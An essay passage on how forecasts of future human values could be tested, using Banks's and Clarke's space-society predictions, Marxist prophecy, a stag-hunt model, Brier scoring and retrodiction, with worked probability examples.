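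Björn Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, proposes that the programme should focus on disagreements and on comparing axiologies. A similar focus would help test forecasts, because evidence is most useful where theories disagree. Banks and Cockell both expect people in habitats to depend closely on one another, so observing that dependence wouldn't favour either of them, though seeing who controls the oxygen after a century might.

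Recent work tends to concern technologies much closer to the present. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests that working with swarms of machines may change what emergency responders feel they ought to do, as well as what they can do. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a review of research on how people use computers, found that researchers' visions of the future mostly treat technology as the main cause of change. Danaher warns against this sort of narrow framing.

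### What can a story show?

Writing a story can test whether a set of values and circumstances fits together. *Future of Values* gives the example of a society that greatly admires science but doesn't fund it. A novelist describing a working day in one of its laboratories would soon have to explain who paid for the equipment.

Stories can also expose a mechanism. People in the Culture can drug themselves without harming their health. Banks argues that if everybody chose to spend most of their time intoxicated, the society would know that something was wrong with its reality and would, he hopes, make it more appealing. How much people used a free and harmless escape would show how much they disliked ordinary life. But a ruler might be quite happy with intoxicated subjects and do nothing to improve their lives.

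We can't learn from a story how often something happens, because its author chooses the outcome. Leinster and Yefremov both imagined crews meeting in deep space, but they disagreed about whether the crews needed to fear each other. If nine out of ten novels had peaceful aliens, we would learn something about novelists and their readers. Danaher adds that authors often follow one or two changes and hold everything else constant, for instance by imagining perfect surveillance but no progress in genetic engineering.

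Experiments can supply some of the missing frequencies. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes experiments on how people respond to speculative technologies. Researchers could put volunteers in simulated habitats, give one person in half of the habitats control of the air, and count how often those people abused the power. This would measure the frequency only among present-day people who knew they could go home.

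### Tests that researchers could run now

Retrodiction means applying a method to the past and checking the result. Suppose we used only what people knew in 1800 to forecast today's values. Danaher's triangle would probably have had no machine corner, and Morris's theory would probably have had no fossil-fuel stage, because hardly anyone could have known how important those technologies would become. A method that looked for moral disagreement might have done well on slavery, which people were already fighting over, but badly on sustainability.

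Forecasters might have done better by extending a moral principle consistently. In the 1780s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that the suffering of animals matters and that the law shouldn't punish sex between men. But we remember him partly because many people now agree with him, and we have forgotten most of the thinkers whose principles led them to conclusions that few people later accepted.

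A fair test would fix the method before anyone chose the questions. If the method then answered 15 out of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, that would be impressive, since random guessing would do as well only about 2% of the time. But if all 20 answers depended on four independent trends, random guessing would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time. Retrodiction, or testing a method on past changes, can show that the method would have failed badly, but a success is much weaker evidence that it works, because anyone who designs a method today already knows how the last two centuries went.

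Societies that developed with little contact offer something closer to independent cases. The ancestors of the Moriori, a Polynesian people, left New Zealand for the Chatham Islands about 500 years ago. The Moriori outlawed killing, while Māori in New Zealand continued to fight wars. In 1835 two Māori groups invaded the islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori. This was a small example of selection for expansion. The two peoples' values diverged even though they came from much the same culture. But the Moriori had a colder climate, different food and a much smaller population, and we can't tell from one comparison which difference mattered.

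In 1968 Clarke urged students of "astrosociology" to hurry with such comparisons, because he thought the twentieth century would be the last with very different cultures on Earth. He was right that satellites would carry television to remote places, but in Jackson and Medvedev's surveys, national values had moved further apart on most questions.

Formal models let researchers change one assumption at a time. In the stag hunt, a game that Danaher mentions, two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and anyone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If a share *p* of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter who meets people at random earns 4*p* on average, which is more than a hare is worth only if *p* is above 75%. If people copy whatever pays best, the result is path-dependent. A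 group that starts with 80% stag hunters will end up fully cooperative, while one that starts with 70% will stop cooperating.

Now suppose that people can achieve very little alone, as in a habitat where nobody can make their own air. If a hare is worth only 0.2, cooperation takes over whenever more than 5% of people start out cooperating, so nearly all groups converge on it. This supports the logic of Banks's claim and shows that it depends on nobody being able to do well alone. The model doesn't show whether real habitats would be like this. A despot who controls the oxygen can do very well alone, and people who cooperate perfectly with one another might be doing so to attack their neighbours.

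Researchers can also score forecasts that cover only a few years. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% probability that acceptance of divorce will rise in Brazil by the next World Values Survey would score 0.04 if it rose and 0.64 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an average below that over many questions shows skill.

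*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that using a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. It also cites a review of 25 experiments in which other methods of influencing priorities had small-to-medium effects. The paper distinguishes these flexible priorities from enduring values. A forecaster could therefore become good at predicting short-term shifts in priorities and still know little about how values change in the long run.

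Someone who forecasts technology well may not forecast values well, and may be accurate over ten years but not over ten thousand. In *Foreseeing the Future* (1962), Clarke correctly predicted electronic mail, telecommuting and cheap long-distance calls. His 1968 forecast about cultures was much less successful.

### The classless society

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had a detailed and very confident theory of why society would change. They argued that the way people produce goods shapes their laws, politics and ideas. They predicted that capitalism would concentrate wealth in fewer hands until the workers took over industry. With no private owners left, classes would disappear, and eventually the state would too. They generally expected the revolution to begin in the most advanced industrial countries.

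Instead, communist parties first took power in largely agricultural countries, including Russia and China, while workers in the richest capitalist countries became much better off. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to have largely built a communist society by 1980. In 1980 the Soviet Union still had a privileged class of officials and a powerful secret police, and it broke up in 1991.

Marx's followers found explanations for the failures. Lenin, for example, argued that profits from empire had bought off some workers in rich countries. He may have been partly right, but the philosopher Karl Popper complained that Marxists kept reinterpreting their theory until nothing could refute it. Marx gave no deadline, so a defender can still say that the classless society will come.

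The forecast may also have helped to prevent what it predicted. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance partly to draw workers away from socialism. Danaher draws on Popper's general point that people learn of predictions about themselves and react to them. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) quotes a similar warning that how we describe the future affects what it will be like. Our descendants can react to our forecasts, unlike aliens who have never heard of us.

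Like Marx, Banks expects material conditions to produce a new kind of society, whatever came before it. The rebels in his argument could lose any number of times without proving him wrong.

### Banks's forecast with a deadline

To test "socialism within, anarchy without", we have to decide in advance what would count as a failure. One possible version is:

| Part of the forecast | Testable version |
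|---|---|
| Population | Every space habitat that reaches 1,000 residents and produces its own air, water, food and most spare parts |
| Socialism within | Everyone receives air, water, food and housing whether or not they can pay, and residents control the life support by vote |
| Anarchy without | No outside government or company can tax the habitat or overrule its decisions |
| Timescale | 100 years after the habitat becomes self-sufficient |
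| Prediction | At least 70% of habitats meet both conditions, whoever founded them |
| Evidence against it | Fewer than half meet both, or success rates for free and authoritarian foundings differ by more than 30 percentage points |

The vote matters because a despot could also provide free air. Banks thought a planned economy needed the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens. The count has to include habitats that fail or that a government destroys within the century, because leaving them out would make rebellion look safer than it was.

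Banks didn't choose these numbers. A defender could reasonably ask for 300 years instead of 100, but only before seeing the results.

Suppose that 40 habitats eventually qualify, and that democracies or cooperatives founded half of them and dictatorships or strictly run companies founded the rest.

| Free foundings that meet both conditions | Authoritarian foundings that meet both conditions | Interpretation |
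|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Supports Banks |
| 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Values or institutions depend on who founded the habitat |
| 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Habitats may converge, but not on what Banks predicted |

If each of the 40 habitats had an independent 70% chance of meeting both conditions, the chance that fewer than half would meet them would be about 0.2%. With only five habitats, that chance would be 16%, so we would need to wait for more. Habitats that copied or fought one another would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Even a clear result would be about humans, while Banks's claim is about space-dwellers generally.

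Nobody has built a habitat like this, but researchers could test part of the mechanism now. They could randomly assign crews in sealed buildings to share one air supply or to have separate ones, then record how much food and work the crews shared over six months. If sharing an air supply made no difference, that would be only slight evidence against Banks, because he expected the change to take generations.

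### Clarke's filter with a sample

Clarke expected violent species to destroy themselves before they reached the stars. A testable version might be that, among the first 20 independently evolved starfaring civilisations we can study, no more than two will have seized an inhabited world within 1,000 years of their first interstellar voyage. If 10% of all such civilisations were conquerors, we would find five or more in a random sample of 20 only about 4% of the time, so finding five would be good evidence against his view.

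It would be difficult to get a random sample of civilisations, because conquerors who had spread across many star systems might be easier to find than a gentle species living quietly around one star. Our own survival so far is little help either, since a species that had destroyed itself would have nobody left to do the test.

Finding 20 gentle civilisations wouldn't show that the filter had made them gentle, because they might have started out that way or become gentle through life in habitats, as Banks would expect. If the filter was responsible, there should also be planets where a technological species had destroyed itself. If one in ten such species survived, there would be about nine of these planets for every survivor. Some traces would have disappeared over millions of years, but if explorers searched hundreds of suitable planets thoroughly and found no ruins, Clarke's explanation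 would probably be wrong even if his forecast was right.
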